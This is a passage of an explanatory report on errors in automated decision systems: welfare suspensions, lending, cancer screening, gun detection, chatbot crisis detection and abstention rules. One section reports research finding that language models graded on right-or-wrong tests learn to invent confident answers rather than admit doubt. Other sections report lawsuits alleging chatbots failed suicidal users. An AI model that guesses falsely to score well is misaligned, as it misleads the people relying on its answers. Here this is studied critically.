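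HMRC apologised, brought back a simpler employment check and automatically restored 5,327 payments by mid-November. It had completed 93% of eligible families' cases by the end of December, which left about 1,000 families waiting into the new year. It backdated the payments, but this could not undo any rent payments families had missed in the meantime. By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, or about £63 each. It offered compensation to people who could show financial loss or distress, so this total is a poor measure of the harm the suspensions did to everyone else.

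### Account bans over images of children

When software detects possible child sexual abuse material, online platforms often act before checking whether the detection is correct. They have a stronger reason to do this than a benefits agency does, because a missed case can leave a child in danger and let other people share the images.

In 2022 Kashmir Hill of The New York Times reported on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his toddler's infection because a nurse asked for pictures before a video appointment. His phone copied the photographs to Google, which flagged them and disabled his account. He lost his email, his contacts, years of family photographs and his phone number, which Google also supplied. The police investigator could not reach him because his phone number and email no longer worked, but the police concluded that he had committed no crime. Google rejected his appeal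 and did not restore the account even after the police had cleared him.

Platforms can recognise known abuse images by matching them against a database, but finding new ones requires a learned model. A nurse who sees a father's picture of his child may know why he took it, but a model or human moderator with only the picture lacks that information.

Meta has mistakenly banned users of Instagram and Facebook, but its figure of 635,000 removed accounts does not show how many users appealed or how many of them won. In 2025, Meta restored the accounts of three people soon after the BBC raised their cases, although Instagram had told them their bans were permanent. Three cases chosen by journalists cannot establish an error rate, but they suggest that the ordinary appeal process had failed people whom a closer review would have cleared.

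Even a full count of successful appeals would give only the minimum number of mistaken bans, because some wrongly banned people give up and others may not want to discuss an accusation of child abuse with a stranger. A low success rate would not by itself show that the process was unfair, since many of the people who lose an appeal will be guilty.

### The case for acting first

Officials had good reasons to want faster enforcement. HMRC estimates that fraud and error in child benefit cost £270 million in 2024–25, or 2% of spending. Apart from these checks, HMRC may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday, so a wrong payment can continue for years. Recovering money from someone who has left the country may also be hard. HMRC argued that questioning a small group of suspects was less of a burden than regularly asking all 6.9 million families to prove their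 eligibility.

The travel data did help find wrong payments. HMRC puts the gross savings from the 2025 rollout at £60 million. That is about £6,500 for each ineligible claimant, or several years of payments, so the figure presumably includes money HMRC expected to keep paying if nobody had checked. The total is less than half the £128 million HMRC originally expected for the first year, partly because it opened fewer cases than planned.

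However, HMRC could have made most of those savings by checking with claimants before stopping their payments. At the 2026–27 rate of £27.05 a week for a first child, paying a one-child family for another month costs about £117. If HMRC had done this for all 9,300 ineligible claimants and never recovered the money, it would have lost about £1.1 million, or less than 2% of the savings. There were 14,400 eligible claimants, so suspending first was worthwhile only if it did each of them less than about £76 of harm on average. With two children per family, the limit would be about £126. Unexpectedly losing a month's benefit, on top of filling in a long form and searching for old tickets, could easily do more harm than that.

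HMRC now writes to claimants first and suspends payments only if they do not reply within a month. It has also restored the employment check. It found almost half of the claimants ineligible in the first 650 or so cases it closed under the new process, compared with 39% in the 2025 rollout. This is encouraging, but HMRC had opened almost 4,100 cases, and those it closes first may not be typical. Marks expects the programme to save less than the roughly £350 million HMRC had forecast over five years, though the letter does not attribute the reduction to writing to claimants before suspending payments.

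Acting before checking did not remove the slow manual work either. HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls about the suspensions and still had to check the employment records. Almost a year after MiDAS began in Michigan, a contractor reported that older cases still made up a third of the agency's workload, according to Government Technology.

Robodebt lost money. The wider package of measures that included it was planned to save A$1.5 billion, according to Field's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. The Royal Commission estimated that the scheme cost A$971 million to run, suspend and wind back, and saved about A$406 million, a net loss of A$565 million. The government minister Bill Shorten quoted these estimates in 2023, in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. They predate the latest settlement, which could cost up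 to A$548.5 million including legal and administrative costs. The problem the scheme was meant to solve may also have been smaller than ministers suggested. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) notes that the evidence before the Commission showed very little welfare fraud.

An agency may not anticipate such losses, because false accusations look like income until someone successfully challenges them. Under MiDAS, a false finding of fraud could bring in several times the disputed sum, while a missed fraud cost the state money. The disclosure duty that Cofone and Strandburg propose would also apply when an organisation's errors are mostly in one direction, because the imbalance may show that the design serves the organisation rather than the public. MiDAS would have been an obvious candidate for this duty, since 93% of the reviewed fraud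 findings were wrong.

Stopping a payment immediately makes more sense when the money could disappear within hours, as when a criminal gang files hundreds of claims under stolen names. Even then, the agency can hold the payment without declaring anyone guilty. Michigan later pursued pandemic fraud through investigators and the courts. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues* (2023) reports charges against 162 people, 90 convictions and more than $90 million recovered. Pandemic fraud was a different problem from the discrepancies MiDAS looked for, so the results are not directly comparable. But in those prosecutions, the state had to prove its case before anyone was convicted.

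## Missed cases and errors that are never discovered

Organisations are often much better at detecting one type of error than the other, because their decision in a case affects whether they learn the truth about it. People whom Michigan wrongly accused of fraud had a reason to appeal, and their appeals helped expose the false positives, while claimants who cheated without triggering an alert had good reason to keep quiet.

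Lenders have the opposite problem, because the errors they don't discover are false positives. Suppose a lender uses software to predict which applicants won't repay. If the software misses one, the lender approves the loan and finds out when the borrower defaults. If it wrongly flags someone who would have repaid, the lender refuses the loan and has no repayments to observe.

### The selective labels problem

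Past decisions determine which cases have a known outcome, or "label". Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail, the example Lakkaraju and colleagues used in 2017. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail before trial never learns whether that person would have reoffended if released.

A hypothetical lender receives 1,000 applications a year, 600 from employees and 400 from self-employed people, and 90% of each group would repay. The lender has lent to only 20 self-employed people before, during a recession, and 14 of them repaid, so its model estimates that self-employed applicants have a 70% chance of repaying. The lender approves anyone whose estimated chance is at least 80%.

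| | Employees | Self-employed people |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Model's estimate of repayment | 90% | 70% |
| Lender's decision | Approve | Refuse |
| Would repay | 540 | 360 |
| Would default | 60 | 40 |
| What the lender observes | 540 repay, 60 default | Nothing |

The model predicted that 90% of borrowers would repay, and 90% did, so the lender has no sign of a problem. The lender also refused 360 people who would have repaid, but its records do not show that they would have.

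At the end of the year, the lender retrains the model on its old records and the 600 new outcomes. None of the new outcomes is for a self-employed person, so the estimate for that group stays at 70%, and the lender refuses them again the next year. After ten years, the lender has 6,000 new outcomes, but its only outcomes for self-employed people are still the 20 in its old records.

If the model had made the opposite mistake and estimated a 90% chance of repayment for self-employed people when only 70% of them would repay, the lender would have approved all 400, seen about 120 default, and lowered its estimate. Retraining on visible outcomes is therefore much better at correcting a model that is too optimistic about a group than one that is too pessimistic.

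*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes training only on accepted cases as a "naive solution". It also considers models that change the population they make predictions about. For example, if self-employed people hear that this lender always refuses them, they may stop applying, and the lender will then have no new records of even refusing them.

In medicine, a decision can produce the outcome that seems to justify it. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) examines predictions of recovery after cardiac arrest, where treatment decisions determine which patients can be observed to recover. If doctors withdraw life support because they expect a patient never to wake, the patient dies and the prediction looks correct. A model trained on such records may learn the doctors' pessimism as if it were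 a fact about patients.

### Estimating the hidden errors

One approach is to fill in the missing outcomes with predictions. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes reject inference by extrapolation, which uses a model's estimates as the outcomes for refused applicants. This works if accepted and refused people with the same recorded details would repay equally often, but the lender cannot check that from its own records. In the invented example, the model's mistaken estimate of 70% would be filled in for self-employed people, and the completed data would then seem to confirm it. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) notes that Crook and Banasik tested such corrections on consumer credit in 2004 and found that the assumption behind them held only under narrow conditions.

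Statisticians can also give extra weight to accepted people who resemble the refused ones, but this fails if the lender has accepted nobody like them. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) warn that standard corrections often fail even when the records include everything the decision-makers knew. Where experts consistently agree on a case, they propose using that shared judgement in place of the missing outcome, although experts can also agree because they share a prejudice.

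*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that disagreement between decision-makers can help too, because one might accept someone whom another would refuse. Suppose two loan officers each receive 1,000 applicants at random. The stricter officer approves 600, of whom 60 default. The more lenient one approves 700, of whom 75 default. If the lenient officer approves the same kinds of people as the stricter one, plus 100 who are slightly riskier, then 15 of those 100 defaulted and 85 repaid, so the stricter officer was refusing mostly good borrowers in that group. The estimate would be wrong if the lenient officer had received safer applicants, or if the two officers looked for different qualities. It also doesn't cover the 300 people whom both would refuse.

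The problem is harder when the human decision-maker saw something missing from the records, such as a letter from an employer. In that case, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) needs strong assumptions to get exact estimates and can otherwise give only partial answers. Without any assumptions, the invented lender could say only that it had wrongly refused between 0 and 400 people.

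The lender could get better evidence from an experiment in which it approves 40 of the 400 self-employed applicants at random. If about 36 repaid, the 70% estimate would look very doubtful. If the estimate was right, about 12 would default, and the lender would lose money on those loans. A court could not release dangerous defendants at random, but a benefits agency could check a random sample of the claims its software did not flag.

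Sometimes the outcome can still be observed after a system declines to act. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* records what happened in a cryptocurrency market after a trading program rejected a trade. Even so, the price might have moved differently if the program had bought.

### How two years of follow-up revealed missed cancers

Breast cancer screening programmes can discover many of the tumours they miss, because those tumours eventually cause symptoms. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result but before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. A programme that misses more tumours should have more interval cancers, although not all of these are reading errors, since some tumours may have been invisible or absent at the time of the scan.

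The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) used this measure. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10.

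The Lancet published the final results in January 2026. The table's detection rates come from *Augmentation or erosion?*, which reports them from an earlier analysis of the same women. The other figures come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
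| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, radiologists found 29% more cancers and raised false alarms for about the same share of healthy women, roughly 15 in every 1,000. They also had 44% less reading to do. As with the payroll records in the welfare example, the system seems to have improved the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. The AI's advice helped overall in this trial, although wrong suggestions misled radiologists in the earlier experiment with a sham AI product.

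The trial did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers, despite headlines about a 12% fall. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that AI support did not raise the rate by more than 20%, and it met that target because the data were compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* also reports 27% fewer interval cancers of aggressive subtypes, though Gommers and colleagues present those comparisons only as descriptions.

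The table also shows why sensitivity can rise without an equal fall in harmful misses. Screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but the interval cancer rate was only 0.2 per 1,000 lower, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. Some were presumably dangerous tumours that doctors can now treat earlier. Others might never have harmed the woman, and detecting these is called overdiagnosis. Both kinds of detection raise sensitivity, which would have risen to about 78% even if the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

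Most studies elsewhere also found that AI raised detection, but by less. In Germany, detection was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 screenings with AI and 5.7 without, with almost the same number of women recalled, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a Korean study in which AI support raised detection by 14%, and a Swedish one in which detection stayed about the same when AI replaced one of two radiologists. The review advises against averaging their results with MASAI's, because the studies addressed different questions.

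### The gun at Antioch High School

When gun-detection software misses a gun, the error can become obvious within seconds, yet people may still disagree about why it happened. On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville. He killed a classmate, wounded others, including Antonyous Henin, and then killed himself. The school used gun-detection software from Omnilert, but it raised no alarm about the student's gun. According to Gizmodo, the district had agreed to a two-year, $1 million contract with the company in 2023. Nine months after the shooting, a false alarm from Omnilert's software led police to handcuff students at Kenwood High School.

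District officials said the student was too far from the cameras, as Musa reported for CNN. Omnilert's chief executive said the weapon was not visible and the software had not failed to recognise it. The company later told WPLN News that the district had put the software on only about a quarter of the school's cameras. One of these was in the cafeteria but pointed at a different part of the room. The company also understood that the student had kept the gun hidden until he began shooting. It said the same camera later detected guns that police officers had drawn, and that this showed the system was working.

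If the gun was in view but too far away, a better model or a sharper camera might have caught it. If it was out of view, the software had no image of it to score, so lowering the alert threshold would not have helped. The alerts about police officers show that the software could detect a gun in front of that camera, but not that it would have detected the student's gun from where he stood. The district and Omnilert also each have an interest in their own explanation, because the district chose the cameras and Omnilert sold the software.

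Even by Omnilert's account, the school's protection failed. A buyer needs to know what share of the guns brought into the building the whole installation would catch, and that can be far lower than the software's sensitivity. In a hypothetical school where the software catches 95% of the visible guns in the areas it covers, but covers only a quarter of the places where one might appear, it catches about 24% of visible guns. Guns kept in bags lower the share further, and if a student never takes his gun out, there is no record that the system missed it.

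Henin sued Omnilert. Landymore reports in *Under the Radar* that he also sued the company that installed and maintained the system. His lawyer told WPLN News that Omnilert changed the marketing on its website after the shooting. Omnilert had not answered the lawsuit in court when WPLN News reported on it. The district has since put the software on more cameras and added another company's detection system in all its middle and high schools.

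### False reassurance

A miss does more harm if people are less careful because they trust the system. Safe Schools for Alex, a school-safety group, criticises districts that hurriedly buy a product after a tragedy and then treat the job as done. It notes that Antioch had no traditional metal detectors on the day of the shooting, and that money spent on software cannot also pay for a counsellor or a threat assessment team.

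Suppose staff at a school discover 40% of hidden weapons through tips and searches. The school installs cameras that catch 24%, independently of the staff. If the staff stay as vigilant as before, the school catches 1 − 0.60 × 0.76, or about 54%. But if they relax and discover only 20%, it catches 1 − 0.80 × 0.76, or about 39%, slightly less than before it bought the cameras. (These numbers are invented too, and it isn't clear whether anyone at Antioch relaxed in this way.)

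The same can happen to individuals. A woman with a normal mammogram may wait longer before asking a doctor about a lump, and a nurse may worry less about a patient whose sepsis has triggered no alert. An organisation can reduce this risk by telling people what its system does not check. At Antioch, according to Omnilert, the system did not check three quarters of the cameras.

### Chatbots that look for signs of a crisis

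Companies that run chatbots look for signs that a user may be suicidal, but they have no equivalent of the two-year follow-up in a screening trial. When a user stops writing, the company usually doesn't learn what happened next.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 1,500 in every million, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal plans or intent. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) describes a filter that caught 96.7% of the suicide-related cases in its test set and wrongly flagged 2.2% of the others. Most of its flags were correct because about one in seven cases in the test set concerned suicide. At OpenAI's estimated rate, a filter with the same error rates would find 1,450 people at risk among a million users, miss 50 and wrongly flag about 22,000.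 OpenAI says it has to "tolerate some false positives" to catch a useful share of real cases.

Counting missed cases requires checking conversations that no system flagged. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, did this for Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of them work. They used a language model to search 20,000 real conversations for signs of suicide risk or self-injury, and clinicians reviewed those it flagged that Ash's separate safety filter had not. The clinicians confirmed 80 cases that the filter had missed. The chatbot had still given the user crisis resources in 77 of them, but not in the other three, which all involved self-injury.

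Because the searching model could also have missed cases, clinicians reviewed 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing how it had classified them, and found six people at risk. The model had flagged all six, along with five other conversations, and the chatbot had given all six people crisis resources. This is a good method, but six cases are very few. A model that caught only 60% of such conversations would still catch all six about one time in 20. Stamatis and colleagues calculate that failures probably affect no more than 0.5% of all conversations, which would allow for up to 100 in the 20,000.

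Tests with written cases can include more people at risk, though they are less realistic. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues wrote 14 descriptions of people with suicidal thoughts and tried 16 versions of each on OpenAI's consumer health tool. A banner linking to a crisis line appeared for only four of the 14. It appeared less reliably when the person had a method in mind, although that usually signals greater danger. In one case, adding normal laboratory results made the banner disappear in all 16 versions. Even without the banner, the tool advised that person to see a doctor within two days.

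In the same study, the tool's advice on other medical problems was not urgent enough in 52% of responses to emergencies and too urgent in 65% of responses to minor complaints. The 52% comes from two scenarios, and mostly from one of them, an asthma attack. In a further test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke, the tool's advice was never too weak on urgency.

*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 2,046 messages. Several responded reliably to open disclosures, but all of them handled indirect or ambiguous signals poorly. Newer models may do better. Ash's users sometimes wrote in private codes, and the safety filter missed one that used shapes and colours for different levels of risk. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* notes that indirect language is typical of adolescents, and concludes that nobody knows how accurately chatbots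 in use identify suicidal young people.

Someone writing a novel about suicide can ignore a false alarm that only brings up a banner with a phone number. A message to a friend or relative is harder to undo, because it may reveal something the user wanted to keep private and discourage them from confiding again. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that sends such messages, but only to a person an adult user has chosen in advance. Trained staff review each case first, aiming to take less than an hour, and the message leaves out the conversation. OpenAI concedes that a notification may not always reflect exactly what someone is going through. The review probably prevents some unwanted messages, but an hour may be too long for someone in immediate danger.

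### Lawsuits over suicides

Several families accuse OpenAI of failing people who needed help. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes a mother's claim that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's death. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports a father's allegation that ChatGPT's dark philosophical discussions led his 15-year-old son to take his own life. His case is one of 33 coordinated lawsuits against the company.

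Eight American states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The states say the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

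The lawsuits allege other failures besides missed signals. A chatbot might recognise that a user is in danger and still give a harmful answer, which a better detector alone would not fix. The lawsuits can't be used to calculate an error rate, because they leave out people whom the chatbot helped and deaths that nobody connected with it, but they do reveal conversations that the company might never have examined. OpenAI has acknowledged that its software sometimes failed to block content because a classifier underestimated how serious it was, and said it was adjusting the thresholds. Lowering the thresholds alone would also block more harmless conversations.

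### Guessing a user's age

Chatbot companies also have to decide how to treat users who may be children. ChatGPT estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the topics they discuss, the times of day they use it and the age of the account. This estimate can override the date of birth the user gave, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that anyone estimated to be under 18 automatically gets the teen version, which reduces exposure to content about self-harm, violence and sex.

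Adults wrongly placed in the teen version of ChatGPT can keep using it with restrictions, or prove their age to another company, Persona, by providing a live selfie or a government ID. OpenAI says it doesn't receive the selfie or the ID, and that Persona deletes them within seven days. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that many of these adults object more to handing over additional personal details than to the extra click.

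Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100,000 of a million accounts belong to teenagers, and the system recognises 90% of them but also misclassifies 5% of adults. It puts 90,000 teenagers and 45,000 adults in the teen version, and leaves 10,000 teenagers in the adult one. The adults it moves get an email and a prompt to verify their age, but the 10,000 teenagers get no message, and few of them are likely to complain that they have too few restrictions.

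OpenAI would have the same problem as the lender. If it improved its system using the results of age checks, it would learn mainly from adults who had objected to the restrictions. It could then mistake fewer adults for teenagers without finding out how many teenagers it had missed. Parents who link their accounts to a child's would reveal some of those missed teenagers. To estimate the total properly, OpenAI would have to verify the ages of a random sample of users it treats as adults, and most of the people it asked for a selfie or an ID would be adults it had classified correctly.

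## Designing systems to ask, wait or do less when unsure

ChatGPT's age check acts on its guess and lets adults correct mistakes afterwards. A system can also ask before it acts, wait for better evidence, or take a smaller step that will do less harm if the guess is wrong. But questions interrupt people, waiting delays help, and a smaller step leaves the user more to do.

### When to ask the user

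Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) explained how a system can choose between these options, using LookOut, a Microsoft prototype that worked inside the email program Outlook. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar with a draft appointment.

Horvitz gives each possible outcome a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user. These utilities are invented:

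| | User wants help | User does not want help |
|---|---|---|
| **Act** | 1.0 | 0 |
| **Do nothing** | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| **Ask first** | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Let p be the probability that the user wants help. The expected utility (EU) of a choice is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

**EU(act) = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)**

**EU(do nothing) = p × u(nothing, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(nothing, unwanted)**

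With the invented utilities, acting has an expected utility of p and doing nothing has an expected utility of 1 − 0.5p. A system with only these two choices should therefore act when p is above 2/3 and do nothing when it is below.

Asking is worth 0.9p + 0.8(1 − p), or 0.8 + 0.1p. It is slightly worse than acting when the user wants help, because it adds a step, and much better when they don't. Asking is better than doing nothing when p is above 33% and better than acting when p is below 89%, so the system should ask between those two thresholds instead of switching from doing nothing to acting at 67%.

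That middle range narrows as interruptions become more disruptive. If the user is concentrating on something else, the utility of a needless question might fall from 0.8 to 0.4, and LookOut should then ask only between 60% and 80%. If the utility is 0.2 or lower, asking is never the best choice. LookOut had default utilities, but users could change them or set the two thresholds themselves.

Horvitz also studied when LookOut should offer help. People spent more time on long messages before they wanted the calendar, so LookOut waited longer to interrupt them when a message was long. If a user ignored its question, it withdrew.

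When LookOut could not identify the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week. The user could then find the day themselves, without having to undo a wrong guess. Horvitz gives no error rates for LookOut, so we can't tell how much this helped. But doing less when unsure would have prevented the worst of the damage at Odom & Barlow, whose server could have moved suspected spam to a folder instead of deleting it.

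### Sending doubtful cases to a reviewer

Often the system asks an expert instead of the user. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) studied a model that predicts when the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. They assumed illustrative costs of 100 units for missing a warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for an expert review.

If p is the probability that the water is too warm, dismissing the case has an expected loss of 100p and raising the alarm has an expected loss of 3(1 − p). Sending the case to a reviewer who is always right has a loss of 1, whatever the value of p.

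| Probability of a warm day | Cost of dismissing | Cost of raising the alarm | Cost of review | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 2.99 | 1 | Dismiss |
| 2% | 2 | 2.94 | 1 | Review |
| 30% | 30 | 2.1 | 1 | Review |
| 90% | 90 | 0.3 | 1 | Raise the alarm |

If a case has probability p of being real, dismissing it has an expected loss of 100p, which is less than the loss of 1 from review when p is below 1%. Raising the alarm has an expected loss of 3(1 − p), which is less than 1 when p is above about 67%. The system should therefore dismiss cases below 1%, raise the alarm above about 67%, and send the rest to the reviewer. Without a reviewer, it would have to raise the alarm at anything above 3/103, or about 2.9%.

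Real reviewers make mistakes, as the experiments with deliberately wrong advice showed. If a reviewer is right with probability a, and is equally likely to be wrong about warm and cool days, the expected cost of a review becomes

**1 + (1 − a) × [100p + 3(1 − p)].**

A reviewer who is right 95% of the time is worth consulting only when the probability is between about 1.2% and 24%. At 90% accuracy, the range shrinks to 1.4–13%, and a reviewer who is right less than about two thirds of the time is never worth consulting.

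The upper limit falls much further than the lower one rises. When the probability of a warm day is 50%, raising the alarm automatically has an expected loss of 1.5, because it risks only a minor false alarm. A reviewer who is right 95% of the time might wrongly dismiss a warm day, which brings the expected loss from review to about 3.6. An organisation that sends every uncertain case to a fallible reviewer can therefore do worse than one that acts without review.

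Reviewers may also have too little time for every case in the middle range. Muric and Minton (2026) show in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* that, to get the most cases right, reviewers should take those with probabilities closest to 50%. This assumes calibrated scores and perfect reviewers. When one kind of error is worse than the other, reviewers should start with the cases where review reduces the expected loss most. In the salmon example, review reduces it by 0.5 units for a case at 50% and by about 1.9 units for one at 3%, so the 3% case should come first even though it looks almost certainly harmless.

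### Chow's rule and selective prediction

In 1970 C. K. Chow published a general rule for when a classifier should decline to answer. The system estimates the probability of each possible answer, and gives the most likely one only if the expected penalty for being wrong is less than the penalty for abstaining. Suppose the penalty is 10 for a wrong answer and 2 for abstaining. The system should then abstain when its chance of being wrong is above 20%. For a yes-or-no question, this means abstaining when the probability of "yes" is between 20% and 80%. The range is symmetrical because this version treats both errors as equally bad.

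Yu and colleagues tested a version of Chow's rule with their unequal costs on 1,208 days of river data, using a simulated perfect reviewer. The rule sent 31% of days for review and cost 0.416 units a day, compared with 0.596 for a fully automatic threshold. A more elaborate method, which combined six signs of uncertainty, was slightly better at ranking days by how likely the model was to be wrong. But it cost more than the rule, at 0.567 units a day, because it sent 44% of days for review.

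Selective prediction starts from a target error rate instead of a cost. Developers rank a set of test cases by the model's confidence and see how many errors it makes if it answers only the most confident ones. In this invented example, the model has 1,000 test cases:

| Cases answered | Errors among them | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 1% |
| 700 | 14 | 2% |
| 900 | 45 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 80 | 8% |

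An organisation that accepts a 2% error rate would let the system answer 700 cases and abstain on 300. The share of cases it answers, here 70%, is called its coverage. The 300 cases it leaves contain 66 of the 80 errors, so whoever handles them has the hardest part of the work.

The 2% is an estimate from a limited sample, so the true rate may be higher. Messoudi and Mansar tested a stricter method called Learn Then Test, which approves a threshold only if chance is an unlikely explanation for its good results. Suppose the organisation's limit is 5%, and it accepts a 10% risk of approving a threshold that breaks the limit. If a threshold produces 2 errors in 100 test cases, the method rejects it, because a system with a true error rate of 5% would do that well about 12% of the time. If it produces 4 errors in 200, the observed rate is still 2%, but the larger sample gives better evidence.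 The method approves the threshold, because a system with a true error rate of 5% would do that well only about 3% of the time.

Learn Then Test, which includes a safety margin, exceeded the limit in 7.8% of Messoudi and Mansar's settings. Simpler methods without that margin exceeded it in roughly half. The systems in the study had nobody to ask when unsure, so they fell back on a cautious default, such as blocking a message. When Learn Then Test could not approve any threshold, the system had to use the default for every case, which is safe but makes the model useless.

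### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction produces a list of plausible answers instead of a single one. A common version has four steps:

1. The developers set aside some cases with known answers that they did not use to train the model, say 99 of them.
2. For each case, they measure how poorly the true answer fitted the model's prediction, for example as 1 minus the probability the model gave it.
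3. They sort these 99 numbers from smallest to largest. For a 90% guarantee, they take the 90th as the cut-off, because 90 is 90% of 99 + 1. Suppose it is 0.75.
4. For each new case, the system lists every answer whose number is 0.75 or less, which means every answer with a probability of at least 25%.

If the model gives a scan a 92% chance of showing a tumour, the list contains only "tumour", so the system can act. If it gives 60% to "tumour" and 40% to "no tumour", the list contains both, so the system can pass the scan to a doctor.

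If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 others, its number is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when all the numbers are sorted from smallest to largest. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the list contains the true answer. This guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, though a poor model will often list both answers.

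The 90% is an average over many cases and many possible sets of calibration cases, so it doesn't guarantee 90% for any particular patient. If the lists include the right answer for 96% of 900 straightforward patients but only 36% of 100 patients with a rare condition, the average is still 90%. Developers can calibrate separately for groups they know about, but each group then needs enough cases of its own.

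Even with this guarantee, the system can be wrong more than 10% of the time when it acts. Suppose it produces 1,000 lists, of which 400 contain both "tumour" and "no tumour" and 600 contain only one answer. The 400 longer lists must include the right answer. If 100 lists are wrong, all of them are among the 600 on which the system acts, so it is wrong about one time in six when it acts.

If conditions change, the new case no longer comes from the same source, and the guarantee no longer holds. Yu and colleagues tested their river model at ten other stations, where it was wrong on 34% to 83% of days. Chow's rule sent only 8% to 36% of days for review, presumably because the model was often both confident and wrong. A rule based on confidence can therefore send too few cases for review when the model is least accurate.

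The researchers also built a check that compared each day's weather and river readings with the training data. It flagged every day at all ten stations as unfamiliar and sent them all to the reviewer. This was the cheapest policy at eight stations, but only if the reviewer was perfect and had unlimited time. The model contributed nothing to these decisions and would need local data before anyone could rely on it.

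### Why language models guess

Language models can abstain by saying "I don't know", but they often invent an answer instead. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that models invent answers partly because some facts follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. A model could still avoid inventing answers by declining to answer.

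The other explanation is that developers grade models in a way that discourages them from admitting doubt. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure can expect 0.3 points from a guess and none from admitting doubt, and a guess with any chance of being right has the higher expected score. Developers who train a model to score well on such tests are therefore training it to guess. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

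They propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers, and setting the penalty to match. If the confidence target is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right can then expect

**p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)**

points from answering, which is above zero only when p is above t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) At a target of 75%, the model that is 30% sure can expect to lose 1.8 points by guessing, so it should abstain.

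The proposed penalty works only as well as the model's estimate of its own confidence, so a model that is wrongly 95% sure of a birthday will still answer. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty would depend on the harm a wrong answer does, which varies between users. They also acknowledge that grading answers only as "right", "wrong" or "I don't know" ignores degrees of error and ambiguous questions. A model with a search engine can still gain by guessing when the search finds nothing. They support the proposal with mathematics and a survey of tests, but they did not retrain a model under the new grading to see whether it guessed less.

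### Agents that act too soon

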